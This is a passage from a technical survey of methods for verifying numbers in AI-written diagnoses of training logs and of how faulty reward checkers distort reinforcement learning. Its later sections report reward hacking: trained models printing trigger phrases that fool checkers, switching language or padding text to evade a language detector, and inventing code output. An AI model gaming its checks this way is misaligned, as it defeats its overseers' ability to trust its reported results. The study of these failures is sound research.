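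Their checker also tests whether a match could be a coincidence. It repeats the scoring with up to ten decoys, which are the same number shifted up or down by 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 units in its last decimal place. The strict setting uses all ten and certifies the original only if no decoy scores as high. This would often reject correct claims about a learning curve, where 0.79, 0.81 and 0.83 may all appear under the same label. An explicit pointer avoids the problem because the program does not have to infer which entry the writer meant.

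The rounding rule in Proof-Carrying Numbers is also flawed because it rounds both the displayed value and the stored value before comparing them. Solatorio's example displays a growth rate of 5.7 as 6, which is reasonable. But as formally written, the rule also accepts a displayed 6.4, because 6.4 and 5.7 both round to 6. The problem is worse for rates stored as fractions. Under whole-number rounding, 0.40 and 0.04 both become 0, so even diagnosis A would pass if it cited the late success rate.

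The remedy is to take the precision from the number as displayed. Alfaqeeh and colleagues accept a stated value $v$ with $d$ decimals if the recorded value $u$ satisfies

$$|u - v| \le \tfrac{1}{2} \times 10^{-d}$$

For percentages, they also try $100u$. A recorded 5.7 supports a displayed 6, which may differ from the record by up to 0.5, but not a displayed 6.4, which may differ by only 0.05.

Tolerances must also be smaller than the change being reported. With an absolute tolerance of 0.05, "success rose from about 0.04 to about 0.06" would pass against a log in which success fell from 0.06 to 0.04. The alias rule, as written, does not require the text to show the scale, so a plain 5.7 could match a stored 5,700.

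Another limit is that the program can verify only the numbers that the model tags. Solatorio mentions early experiments in which models tagged numbers reasonably often, but gives no rate. A person can see that a mark is missing, but a model that turns the diagnosis into a new prompt reads the number whether or not it is marked. A training loop therefore has to deal with unmarked numbers before the learner receives the text. Words such as "doubled" and "collapsed" are harder to catch because they describe a quantity without a digit.

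### Recomputing derived values

Proof-Carrying Numbers checks single stored values, and Solatorio leaves ratios and totals to future work. To cover these, the evaluator could supply a formula or a short piece of code with pointers to its inputs. The program would then run it on the log and compare the result with the number in the text. SymGen already allows simple expressions inside a placeholder, such as adding the scores of two quarters to get the half-time score.

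*TimeSage-MT* (Kong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses recomputation to grade agents that analyse time series over several turns of conversation. A language model wrote the conversations for the 240 tasks, but the numerical reference answers come from code run on the series. Fixed rules compare the agent's stated values with those answers. The system also runs the agent's Python code and compares its output with the reference.

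The program should compute from the unrounded values and round once at the end. Suppose success fell from 16 in 250 episodes to 9 in 250. The rates are 0.064 and 0.036, which a diagnosis would show as 0.06 and 0.04. The fall is 0.028, or 0.03 after rounding. A checker that subtracted the displayed rates would get 0.02 and reject a diagnosis that correctly reported 0.03.

Kong and colleagues' reference code is part of the benchmark, so the agent cannot choose it. An evaluator that writes its own formula could justify the 0.40 in diagnosis A as ten times the late success rate, and the arithmetic would be correct. A safer design offers a short list of named operations, such as difference, ratio, mean and slope, and does not allow arbitrary constants. The claim then has to name the operation, so that "fell by a third" and "fell by two percentage points" refer to different calculations.

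Leaving the arithmetic to a program also prevents some mistakes. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 200 school mathematics problems in which one number had been replaced by a large random one.

It solved 64% of them by reasoning in words, 75% with SymGen expressions and 79.5% by writing full programs. On problems with ordinary numbers, all three methods reached 95%. Many of SymGen's remaining errors came from plausible but incorrect formulas, which recomputation cannot detect.

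"Rose" and "fell" are derived values too, because they state the sign of a difference. In *Provenance Before Prose*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how often reports on clinical trials reversed the direction of a known result. They compared seven methods, with 120 reports for each. In one method, the model chose the values and a fixed template printed them. Of its 119 reports that stated a clear direction, 17 (14.3%) had it backwards, so printing numbers by program doesn't ensure that the stated direction is right. The rate was 12.0% with no added control, 8.9% with an instruction to be faithful and 11.2% with structured output. Each method produced four reports on each of only 30 trial results, so the differences are too small to rank these four methods.

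Fan and colleagues' own method, claim-locked reporting, is stricter than any of the forms above. Before the model writes anything, a program lists the permitted claims and fixes the source, numbers, direction and strongest allowed wording of each. The model adds only the connecting text. None of the 116 reports with a clear direction reversed it. The design nearly guarantees this, because the program receives the correct direction and prints it. The result therefore does not test whether the method can find the right direction in raw data.

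Locking can also prevent a misleading omission. In one of Fan and colleagues' brain-imaging datasets, 10,041 connections differed between obese and normal-weight participants, but only 8 still differed after the analysis adjusted for body mass index, the measure that defined the two groups. The program puts both counts in one claim, so a report cannot present the first without the second. A similar rule could require every claim about shaped reward to include the success rate. Diagnosis C would then have to include the success rate of 0.04, which contradicts it. However, someone has to anticipate which claims to permit, and an evaluator is often most useful when a run fails in a way nobody anticipated.

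### Critiques that carry a witness

Some claims need more than a number as evidence. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares models on mathematics questions that may be too hard for people to grade in full. A critic that calls an answer wrong must supply a witness, a specific piece of evidence that a verifier can check without assessing the whole answer, such as a counterexample, a failed test or an algebraic error in one line.

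For a question $q$, an answer $a$ and a witness $w$, a verifier $V$ with a limited budget $B$ returns one of three results:

$$\text{Check}_V(w; q, a, B) \in \{\text{upheld}, \text{rejected}, \text{unresolved}\}$$

A critique is valid only if the verifier upholds its witness. Marro and colleagues require the verifier to be sound, meaning that it never upholds an invalid witness, so an upheld critique proves that the answer is wrong. If no critique is upheld, the answer may still contain an error that no critic found. In their experiments, models judge the witnesses and people settle the cases where the models disagree, so the guarantee there assumes that these judges never uphold an invalid witness.

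A program can often be the verifier for a numerical log. For diagnosis E, the witness could be the index of an episode in which the agent collected a high shaped reward without finishing the task, and the program would look up both values. One such episode is enough to show that this can happen, but a claim that it happens often would need a count over all episodes.

Diagnosis D blames the last edit, and its witness would be a comparison run, which is missing. The right result is therefore "unresolved", since the edit may have done harm. A checker with only two outcomes would have to mark the claim true or false without evidence.

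Marro and colleagues also let a critic object that an answer omits the steps needed to check it. Under the same rule, a diagnosis with a missing pointer would be at fault even if the number were correct.

### A checking algorithm

The following procedure combines pointers to single cells, matching at the displayed precision, and recomputation:

1. Require the evaluator to submit each numerical claim as a record with a quantity, a time, a unit, a stated value and a pointer to one cell. For a derived value, require a named operation and a pointer to each input. Fail any number in the text that has no record.
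2. Follow each pointer, and fail the claim if the cell does not exist.
3. For a direct citation, compare the quantity, time and unit in the record with the cell's labels. For a derived value, do the same for each input. Fail any mismatch.
4. Compare each directly cited value with its cell at the displayed precision.
5. Recompute each derived value from the unrounded cells, and check its size and sign. Treat "rose" and "fell" as differences.
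6. Write the quantity names, values and direction words in the final text from the records.
7. As an optional uncertainty test, divide each claimed change by its standard error. Fail the change if the result is between −1.96 and 1.96, and mark it untested if the log lacks the data for a standard error.
8. Mark any remaining statement, such as a cause or a conclusion, as unchecked unless it has a witness that the program can verify.

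| Diagnosis | Values (steps 1–6) | Uncertainty test (step 7) | Conclusion (step 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Fails: the late success rate is 0.04, not 0.40 | Not reached | None |
| B | Fails: 0.81 belongs to shaped reward | Not reached | None |
| C | Passes | Reward change untested | "The task is learned": unchecked |
| D | Passes | Fails: the fall is about one standard error | "The last edit did harm": unchecked |
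| E | Passes | Reward change untested | "Reward is being collected without finishing the task": unchecked |

Diagnosis B fails whether it cites the cell for shaped reward, where the quantity does not match, or the one for success rate, where the value does not match. The evaluator could also correctly label its record as shaped reward but still write "success" in the sentence. Step 6 handles that case by printing the name from the record, so the sentence becomes "Mean shaped reward reached 0.81".

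The word "low" in diagnosis E needs a definition before a program can check it. With the threshold of 0.2 from Wang and colleagues' rule, both success rates count as low.

Diagnoses C and E get the same results throughout, although C draws a false conclusion and E a supported one. A system could separate them by defining common conclusions in terms of values in the log. If "learned" is defined as a success rate above 0.9, a program can check the word against the logged rate of 0.04, and diagnosis C fails. This works only for conclusions that the designers thought to define.

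Diagnosis D fails only the optional test, which checks the size of the fall but not its cause. With enough episodes, the same fall would pass, and the claim that the edit caused it would still be unchecked.

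## Measured accuracy of automatic checkers on free text

When an evaluator writes ordinary prose without pointers, a checker has to find the claims before it can test them. It can then pass a false claim or reject a true one. Its accuracy is the share of claims on which its verdict agrees with a careful person's, or with a label that researchers built into the test. Many papers instead report a grounding score, the share of claims that the checker passes. This score can be high because the claims are true or because the checker passes false ones.

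### Matching numbers by rule

The method that takes the least compute compares digits and uses no language model. *Nomad* (Jia, Kamboj and colleagues, 2026) uses it to score reports that an AI system writes after exploring a collection of documents. A program divides each report into sentences, list items and table rows. It extracts every number from the report and the text of its cited sources, and converts each to a standard form, so that "$1.5M" becomes 1500000. It then looks for each of the report's numbers in several places in turn, and the score depends on where it finds a match.

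| Where the program finds the number | Score if the unit has a citation | Score if it has none |
|---|---|---|
| A source cited in the same unit | 1.0 | – |
| A source cited elsewhere in the section | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| A source cited elsewhere in the report | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| An earlier section of the report | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The agent's working history | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Nowhere | 0 | 0 |

If the program cannot open the source cited for a number, that number scores 0.1. The report's score is the average of the scores for all its numbers, so a table of ten minor figures counts ten times as much as the main result.

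Two of these rules give credit to a number because the system wrote it earlier. An invented number scores 0 when it first appears and 0.5 in every later section that repeats it, so a number that appears once in each of four sections averages 0.375. The working history also includes the agent's own hypotheses. A checker for diagnoses should accept only the log as a source, not the evaluator's earlier text.

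A matching number can still belong to the wrong quantity, as in diagnosis B, so Jia and colleagues have a model check separately whether the cited text supports the whole claim. Most of the unsupported numbers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues found were real values in the wrong place, but a number with no source can also match by chance.

### How often an invented number matches

Suppose a diagnosis gives rates to two decimals. There are 101 possible values from 0.00 to 1.00. If the log contains 40 of them, a value invented uniformly at random will match one with probability

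$$\frac{40}{101} \approx 0.40$$

This can happen even with a short log. About 51 recorded values, spread at random over the range, would cover 40 of the 101 on average, and 200 would cover 87.

Requiring the quantity and the time to match reduces the number of log values that count. Suppose the 40 values come from four quantities, each recorded at ten checkpoints, with no repeats:

| What has to match | Log values that count | Chance of a lucky match |
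|---|---|---|
| Value | 40 | 39.6% |
| Value and quantity | 10 | 9.9% |
| Value and time | 4 | 4.0% |
| Value, quantity and time | 1 | 1.0% |

A tolerance of 0.02 either way raises the last figure to about 5%, because five values then match the same cell. Writing the rate to one decimal place raises it to about 9%, because only 11 values are possible.

Models don't invent numbers uniformly at random, and a plausible guess is more likely to match a value in the log. If the success rate stayed between 0.70 and 0.90 and the log contains 18 of the 21 two-decimal values in that range, a random guess from the range matches some value in the log 86% of the time, but matches the right cell only about 5% of the time.

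The hard part for the program is extracting the quantity and the time from the prose. In "Late in training, success reached 0.81", the quantity is clear but the time is vague. A rule could map "late" to episodes 251–500, but if the writer meant the last 50 episodes, the program might reject a true claim. Many systems use a language model for this extraction.

### Splitting text into claims for a model to judge

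Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The Critique of Critique*, present an early method of this kind, called MetaCritique, for checking critiques of model-written answers. GPT-4 first writes a reference answer to the question and a reference critique of the answer under review. It then splits the critiques into atomic information units, the smallest statements that make sense on their own. Finally it judges each unit separately and explains its reasoning. The results give two scores:

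$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{factual units in the critique}}{\text{all units in the critique}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{reference units that the critique covers}}{\text{all reference units}}$$

Diagnosis C from the running example, "Shaped reward rose from 0.42 to 0.81, so the task is learned", has one true unit and one false one, so its precision is 1/2. If a reference diagnosis contains two units, that shaped reward rose and that success stayed below 0.1, diagnosis C covers only the first. Omitting the success rate lowers its recall to 1/2 but does not affect its precision.

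To measure the judge's accuracy, Sun and colleagues collected 300 critiques, 100 written by people and 200 by models. Two postgraduate students labelled the units and a third reviewed their work. The table shows how often other judges agreed with those labels, in per cent.

| Judge | Precision, human critiques | Precision, model critiques | Recall, human critiques | Recall, model critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
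| GPT-4 | 89.1 | 88.0 | 85.5 | 86.8 |
| GPT-4 without a reference answer | 86.4 | 81.5 | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.9 | 77.3 | 80.6 | 81.4 |
| WizardLM 70B, an open model | 79.8 | 72.3 | 72.5 | 71.4 |
| Another person, on 100 random units | 90 | 86 | 86 | 85 |

GPT-4 did about as well as the extra person, although the human figures are uncertain by six or seven percentage points because they come from 100 units. Newer models may do better. The reference answer helped most with critiques written by models, on which GPT-4 scored more than six points lower without it. For a diagnosis of a training run, the log can replace the reference answer, with the advantage that no model wrote it. In MetaCritique, the human annotators also had GPT-4's references, so a mistake in a reference could have misled them and the judge in the same way.

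Sun and colleagues left out tasks in which finding the error requires a tool, such as code generation. Checking a trend over hundreds of episodes may be one of those tasks. Their figures are therefore better evidence of a judge's accuracy on claims it can settle by reading.

Some systems have the judge search for evidence itself. Nomad's verifier receives each finding with its citations removed, so that the mere presence of a citation can't affect the verdict. It splits the finding into smaller claims, searches the data sources for evidence on each one, and marks each as supported or unsupported. A claim that it can't settle within a fixed number of steps counts as unsupported. The finding passes if a large enough share of its claims are supported.

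An average score can hide the failure of the most important claim. One of Jia and colleagues' examples is a finding that more jobs in health and care would help to offset the effects of automation. The verifier gave it 8 out of 10, confirming the figures on staff shortages and job creation but marking the effect on labour's share of income as still an inference. Diagnosis D would also score well under this kind of scoring, because two of its three claims are correct success rates. The claim that fails is that the last edit did harm, and this is the claim a learner would act on.

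### A grounding rate for data-analysis agents

*VeriGraph* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) makes a data-analysis agent record its evidence as it works. The agent writes code, and the system automatically tracks which variables each result came from. The `bind` command attaches a sentence to an existing variable, and the `infer` command derives a new claim from earlier ones and records the reasoning. These records form a graph that leads from the raw data to the final answer.

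`bind` rejects a variable that doesn't exist, but Jin, Yang and colleagues say this check "enforces provenance, not semantic truth". It would accept diagnosis B, so a judge would have to notice the error.

The Grounding Rate used by Jin, Yang and colleagues is the share of atomic claims in an agent's final answers that a judge can trace to the evidence the agent has left. Their trained agent, VeriGraph, which has 8 billion parameters, reached 87.6%. Agents that wrote code in an ordinary loop, without the graph, scored from 59.5% with Qwen3-8B, the model VeriGraph started from, to 78.5% with GPT-5.4. Jin, Yang and colleagues report a 14-point lead over Claude 4.5 Opus, the ordinary agent with the best task score. The lead over GPT-5.4 is 9 points.

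These figures describe the agents, so they don't show how accurate the judge is. Part of the lead may also come from tidier evidence, because the judge can reject a true claim if it cannot find the source in a long transcript.

The version with the highest Grounding Rate in the study, 95.0%, did very poorly on some tasks. It had learned from examples of single steps and from reinforcement learning, but never from complete solutions. Its accuracy on TableBench, a set of questions about tables, was 6.2%, compared with 73.6% for the full version. Grounding fell from 85.3% before reinforcement learning to 76.5% after training with a reward for the final outcome alone. The full version, which also received rewards for working code and valid inferences, ended at 87.6%.

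### Judging an explanation against the raw series

A judge can also read the numbers directly, without retrieval or a graph. Sivalingam, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *TSQueryBench*, tested whether models do this better than they write explanations themselves. They generated 500 artificial time series of 100 to 500 steps, with 50 for each of ten types of question, such as where a spike occurs or whether the volatility changes. Every series comes with three explanations, which a program wrote from the true statistics:

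- **Label 2, correct:** all the values are right.
- **Label 1, partially correct:** the pattern is right, but each number is off by a random amount of up to 15% either way.
- **Label 0, incorrect:** the explanation denies the pattern, puts it in the wrong place, gives it the wrong name or reverses its direction.

In one series, the value jumps from 16.17 to 89.20 at step 35, a rise of about 452%. The partially correct explanation puts the rise at 470%.

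Six models did four tasks. They wrote their own explanations, which a person graded. They also picked the best of the three prepared explanations, labelled single explanations as 0, 1 or 2, and tried to find all the anomalies in a separate set of 100 series. The table gives accuracy on the first three tasks. Random guessing would get a third of the labels right, so the last column corrects labelling accuracy $a$ for chance using $(a - \tfrac13)/\tfrac23$, calculated for this report.

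| Model | Writing | Picking the best | Labelling | Labelling, corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.38 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.30 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.13 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.29 | −0.07 |

Sivalingam and colleagues conclude that models judge numerical explanations considerably more reliably than they write them. The raw scores support this, but guessing raises scores for labelling explanations and hardly affects scores for writing them. After a correction for guessing, the advantage for labelling is clear for Qwen and Gemma 4, smaller for Gemma 3 and very small for DeepSeek. Haiku and Llama labelled explanations no better than chance, and did worse at labelling than at writing.

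The incorrect explanations also have a recognisable style, because the program made them wordy and hedged to look plausible. A model that had learned to reject this style could rule out the incorrect explanation without reading the series, then guess between the other two and pick the best one half the time. Haiku and Llama picked the best one less than half the time.

The writing scores may also be too low. Asked about a change in volatility, Qwen correctly wrote that the swings became smaller, but it placed the change at step 34 instead of 45 and gave no standard deviations. It then picked the right explanation of the same series when given the standard deviations. On questions about a shift in the mean, Qwen scored 0.88 and the other five models scored at most 0.08, a gap that Sivalingam and colleagues attribute largely to answer format. Giving the evaluator the relevant statistics could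 remove some of these errors before the text reaches a checker.

The models were worse at counting anomalies than at finding them. They gave the right number in between 0 and 45% of the series, and when they were wrong, they had usually reported too many. In one series with nine anomalies, Qwen found all nine but also reported two that weren't there. A program is therefore better suited to handling claims such as "reward collapsed nine times".

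None of the six models is a current frontier model, and the data are artificial. GPT-5.6 Sol did far better as the judge in Chen and colleagues' audit. The two tasks are too different to compare directly, but the choice of judge matters a great deal.

### What 67 claims can settle

Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *EG-GRPO*, train agents that search the web and use a model, Qwen-Flash, to judge which of the facts needed for an answer an agent has found. They had people check the judge's verdicts on 67 claims from 10 randomly chosen runs. The judge was right about whether the agent's sources supported the claim for 61 of the 67 claims (91.0%), and right about which source first supported a claim in 94.0% of cases.

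The judge gave 61 correct verdicts out of 67, an accuracy of 91% with a 95% confidence interval of about 82% to 96%. This interval assumes that the claims are independent, but claims from the same run share a topic and a set of sources. If the correlation between verdicts within a run were 0.2, the 67 claims would carry about as much information as 31 independent ones, and the interval would widen to roughly 76% to 97%. Measuring an accuracy near 91% to within three points would take about 350 independent claims.

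A single accuracy figure also combines false passes with false rejections. By the judge's count, a typical successful run had found 42% of the facts it needed, and a typical failed run had found 26%. A judge that always answered "not supported" would therefore be right on roughly 60 to 75% of the claims.

The balance between accepting false claims and rejecting true ones depends on how accurate the evaluator is. Suppose a checker is right 91% of the time on true and false claims alike, and 95% of an evaluator's claims are true. Out of 1,000 claims, 50 are false, and the checker rejects about 45 of them. It also rejects about 86 of the 950 true claims, so roughly two thirds of its rejections are mistakes. A diagnosis with ten true claims would keep all ten only 39% of the time. For a good evaluator, this checker might remove more useful information than error.

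The claims in Luo and colleagues' work are about facts on web pages, such as the year a concert tour ended. A judge can often find such a fact stated in a sentence, but checking a claim about a log may require arithmetic. Their figure is therefore weak evidence of how well a judge would do on training curves.

### Which errors each checker misses

The following table is inferred from how the methods work, not measured, although TSQueryBench is relevant to some entries in the last column.

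| Error | Number matching | Model judging claim by claim | Model reading the raw series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit: "40 minutes" for a logged 40 seconds | Misses it if it compares only digits | Can catch it if the evidence gives the unit | Misses it if the series has no unit label |
| Rounding: 0.82 for a logged 0.8137 | Catches it, but an exact search also rejects the correct 0.81 | May accept the near miss | May accept the near miss |
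| Sign: "rose from 0.04 to 0.06" when the rate fell | Misses it, since both values exist | Can catch it if the evidence gives the times | Can catch it |
| Derived value: "fell by 0.05" for a fall of 0.02 | Misses it if 0.05 is anywhere in the log, and may reject the correct 0.02 | Has to do the arithmetic, unless the evidence includes it | Has to do the arithmetic, and is weak at counting |
| Omitted contrary value: diagnosis C | Misses it | Misses it, unless it also measures recall against a good reference | Misses it if the value is in another series |
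| Vague claim: "Training was unstable" | Ignores it | Applies its own idea of "unstable" | Applies its own idea of "unstable" |

Deterministic rules like those in the previous section handle the first four errors well if the evaluator supplies pointers. Handling the last two requires compulsory values and words defined by thresholds.

A checker can also omit vague claims before they reach the judge. Jia and colleagues' factuality check extracts only claims that contain a specific fact, such as a quantity, a date or a named entity. That is sensible for scoring reports, but in a diagnosis it would leave "the reward function is confusing the agent" unchecked, and a model rewriting the reward function might act on that claim first.

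### Why accuracy can fall once a learner trains against the checker

A checker's measured accuracy is an average over the texts in the test set. If passing the check earns reward, training changes which texts the evaluator writes, so the average no longer applies to them.

Suppose a checker passes 1% of false claims that contain a wrong value and every false claim that contains no number. In the test set, 95% of the false claims contain a wrong value and 5% contain no number. The checker then passes

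$$0.95 \times 0.01 + 0.05 \times 1 \approx 0.06$$

of the false claims, which looks good. Now the evaluator trains with the checker's verdict as its reward. Wrong values rarely earn anything and vague falsehoods always do, so the mixture shifts. If half of the false claims come to contain no number, the checker passes about 50% of them, although nothing in the checker has changed.

Random mistakes by a judge matter too, because training compares several attempts. Suppose that, under GRPO, the evaluator writes eight false diagnoses of a run, and the judge wrongly passes each with probability 0.09. If its mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one passes is $1 - 0.91^8$, or about 53%. In those groups, a false diagnosis gets a positive advantage. Later updates will tend to cancel the effect of random passes, but if the judge consistently passes false diagnoses that contain a certain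 phrase, training will make that phrase more common.

The same weakness can affect the evaluation of the trained model. Luo and colleagues use Qwen-Flash both to supply rewards during training and to grade the final answers on their benchmarks. Qwen-Flash has the correct answers when it grades, which limits the risk, but a pattern in the trained model's answers that misled it during training could still raise the reported score. A separate judge for the final evaluation would help show whether this had happened.

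Measuring how far learners exploit such weaknesses in practice requires training runs that use checkers as rewards. During such a run, people can label new claims from the current version of the evaluator at regular intervals. The claims that the checker has passed are the most informative about exploitation, because any successful exploit will be among them. If people label 100 randomly chosen passes and find no false claims, the true share of false claims among the passes is probably below 3%.

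## How a false diagnosis changes an update in theory

If a system turns each diagnosis into a score, a false diagnosis can reward the learner for failing. This can slow, stop or reverse training, depending on how much more often good attempts earn the reward than bad ones and on whether the learner can cause false diagnoses itself.

### The simplest case

Suppose the evaluator reads the log of one attempt and ends its diagnosis with a verdict that pays 1 or 0. It pays for a good attempt with probability TPR (the true positive rate) and for a bad one with probability FPR (the false positive rate). If the learner succeeds with probability $p$, its expected reward is

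$$p \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-p) \cdot \text{FPR} = \text{FPR} + (\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})\,p$$

The slope, TPR − FPR, is called Youden's index, or $J$. It is 1 for a perfect evaluator.

When an evaluator rewards 90% of good attempts and 30% of bad ones, a learner that always fails gets an average reward of 0.30, one that succeeds 30% of the time gets 0.48, and one that always succeeds gets 0.90. Reward still rises with success, but with a slope of 0.6 rather than the 1 of an error-free evaluator. If the two rates are equal, reward doesn't depend on success. If the evaluator rewards 40% of good attempts and 60% of bad ones, the slope is −0.2 and the learner gets the most reward by always failing.

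High accuracy does not guarantee a positive slope. An evaluator that calls every attempt bad has a slope of zero, however often it is right.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove the same formula in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* and state its assumptions. The two error rates must be the same for every task and attempt. Given whether an attempt is good, the evaluator's mistakes must also be independent of everything else in it.

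### What GRPO's normalisation changes

GRPO's subtraction of the group average removes the constant FPR. Because of the division by the standard deviation in its original form, multiplying all the rewards by a constant makes no difference either. This cancels an obvious repair. A designer who knows both error rates could replace each reward $R$ with

$$\hat{R} = \frac{R - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

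For rates of 0.9 and 0.3, a pass becomes 1.17 and a fail becomes −0.5. These values average to 1 for good attempts and 0 for bad ones, as they should. But after normalisation, the advantages are the same as without the repair, so Cai and colleagues apply their corrections after normalising.

The noise itself does not cancel, because the mistakes add to the spread of the rewards. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that the expected gap between the advantages of good and bad attempts is

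$$\frac{J}{\sigma}, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{q(1-q)}, \qquad q = \text{FPR} + Jp$$

where $q$ is the share of attempts that earn the reward. At a success rate of 30%, the evaluator with rates of 0.9 and 0.3 produces a gap of 1.20, compared with 2.18 for a perfect one. The learner therefore gets 55% of the clean signal. At a success rate of 99% it gets only 19%, because a perfect evaluator's rewards hardly vary by then, while the noisy evaluator's still do.

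Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies isolated mistakes. Suppose all eight attempts in a group are bad and the evaluator passes one by mistake. That attempt's advantage is 0.875 before the division and 2.65 after it. Without the mistake, the learner would have learned nothing from the group.

This may explain a result reported in *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty reward checks. In one study it covers, reversing all the rewards in up to 15% of groups kept the best validation reward within 2 points of a clean run's, while reversing 10% of individual rewards lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. If every attempt in a group fails, reversing all the rewards leaves them equal, so the group still has no effect.

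### Slower learning or a lower ceiling

Rad and colleagues treat the answers to one prompt as a small set of recurring solutions, some good and some bad. They model the average effect of many small updates, assuming errors are independent. If $J$ is positive, the success rate rises towards 100%, and noise affects only how fast it rises. If $J$ is zero, the success rate drifts, and if $J$ is negative, it falls towards zero. The model must already succeed sometimes, because GRPO can only reinforce solutions that the model samples.

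They tested the theory on Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model that solved 12.8% of a set of Python problems before training. During training, they randomly reversed some unit-test results. The table shows accuracy after 1,410 steps, averaged over five runs for each setting.

| $J$ | TPR | FPR | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 16.0% |
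| 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.16% |

The order matches the theory, but the runs were too short to show whether noisy training would eventually catch up. The length limit may also have contributed to the collapse in the last row. Answers that exceeded it received zero reward, which could have made the true slope more negative than −0.1.

In the two settings with $J = 0.3$, rejecting good answers did less harm than accepting bad ones. Rad and colleagues' theory of late training implies the opposite, that errors should die out faster if the evaluator never rejects a good answer, although they say it supports the result. Their formula for the advantage gap explains the result better. At a success rate of 12.8%, the gap is 1.56 for the evaluator that rejects good answers and 0.68 for the one that accepts bad ones. Above 50%, the order reverses.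 These figures assume large groups and the same success rate on every problem, so they are only a rough guide.

The claim that noise affects only speed also depends on the training objective. Many systems add a KL penalty, which charges the learner for moving away from the model it started from. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, prove that with this penalty, noisy training settles at a lower success rate however long it runs. If the starting rate is $p_0$ and the penalty has strength $\beta$, the final rate $p^*$ satisfies

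$$\log\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} = \log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} + \frac{J}{\beta\,\sigma(p^*)}$$

With a starting rate of 30% and a very strong penalty, $\beta = 2$, a perfect evaluator raises the learner's rate to 54%, and the one with rates of 0.9 and 0.3 raises it to 44%. Rad and colleagues also find that a KL penalty stops training short of 100%, so the two theories agree when the objective is the same.

Real models differ more than either theory predicts. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which Qwen2.5-7B's score on a mathematics test rose from 4.8% to 72.0% even though the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed. It reached 75.9% with clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% reversed, where $J$ is still 0.4.

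### When the learner can cause the mistake

Now suppose the evaluator mistakenly rewards 95% of bad attempts whose logs end with the line "all checks passed". The learner controls what it prints. An ordinary policy that is right 30% of the time gets an average reward of 0.48, and one that is always right gets 0.90. A policy that always fails but prints the line gets 0.95, more than either.

A test before training could easily miss this. If the line appears in 1% of bad attempts, it raises the overall FPR only from 0.30 to about 0.307, and $J$ stays close to 0.6.

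Random misreadings largely cancel over many attempts, but a systematic one reinforces itself, because training makes the misread behaviour more common and so leads to more misreadings. Averaging several judgements doesn't prevent this. Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* that scoring an answer on ten equally weighted criteria cuts the variance of independent errors to a tenth, but they note that systematic errors do not average away.

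In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) deliberately added both kinds of error to a checker for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B for up to 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. With a correct checker, both models improved from about 20% of sums correct to 90%.

| Planted error | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| Reverses 20% or 50% of the verdicts on right or wrong answers at random | Mostly slower, with a similar final score |
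| Rejects right answers that use a common formatting mark | Slower |
| Rejects right answers in English | Much slower |
| Accepts wrong answers that are close enough | Levels off too low |
| Accepts any answer that contains "Certainly" | Levels off too low |
| Accepts any answer that contains "python" | Collapses |

When English answers received no reward because of false rejections, Qwen avoided the rejections by switching to Chinese, and OLMo avoided them by adding repetitive English words that misled the language detector.

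The two trigger words had different effects because they came with different behaviour. With "Certainly", the model put the word in front of mostly sound arithmetic. According to Gupta and Joshi, its score levelled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% for clean training. With "python", it wrote code and then made up the output, and its score fell to 0.6%.

Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the conditional advantage of a trigger, which is the average true advantage of the answers that contain it:

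$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y)$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of answers with trigger $t$, and $A^*$ is the advantage that a correct checker would assign. Common triggers with a negative $C$ led to collapse, and those with a positive $C$ tended to make training level off. Rare triggers with a negative $C$ usually died out. In the invented example, the learner would get a reward of 0.95 for printing the line, but it may therefore never print the line often enough to learn from that reward.

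The size of the reward also matters. Gupta and Joshi report that the models did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. In the invented example, a line with a reward of 0.50 would beat the ordinary policy's 0.48 at first, but the policy would do better once it was right more than a third of the time.

Egashira and colleagues changed the checker that accepted near misses to accept them only on one side of the right answer. The changed checker accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but training went worse, especially for OLMo, probably because the reward pushed every estimate in the same direction. An evaluator that always reads values slightly too high could harm training in the same way, even if its average error is small.

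A systematic error can also harm learning even when the learner does not exploit it. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that replaced correct reference answers with the learner's own typical mistakes. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. An evaluator built on the same model as the learner might make these same mistakes.

### Random rewards and the base model

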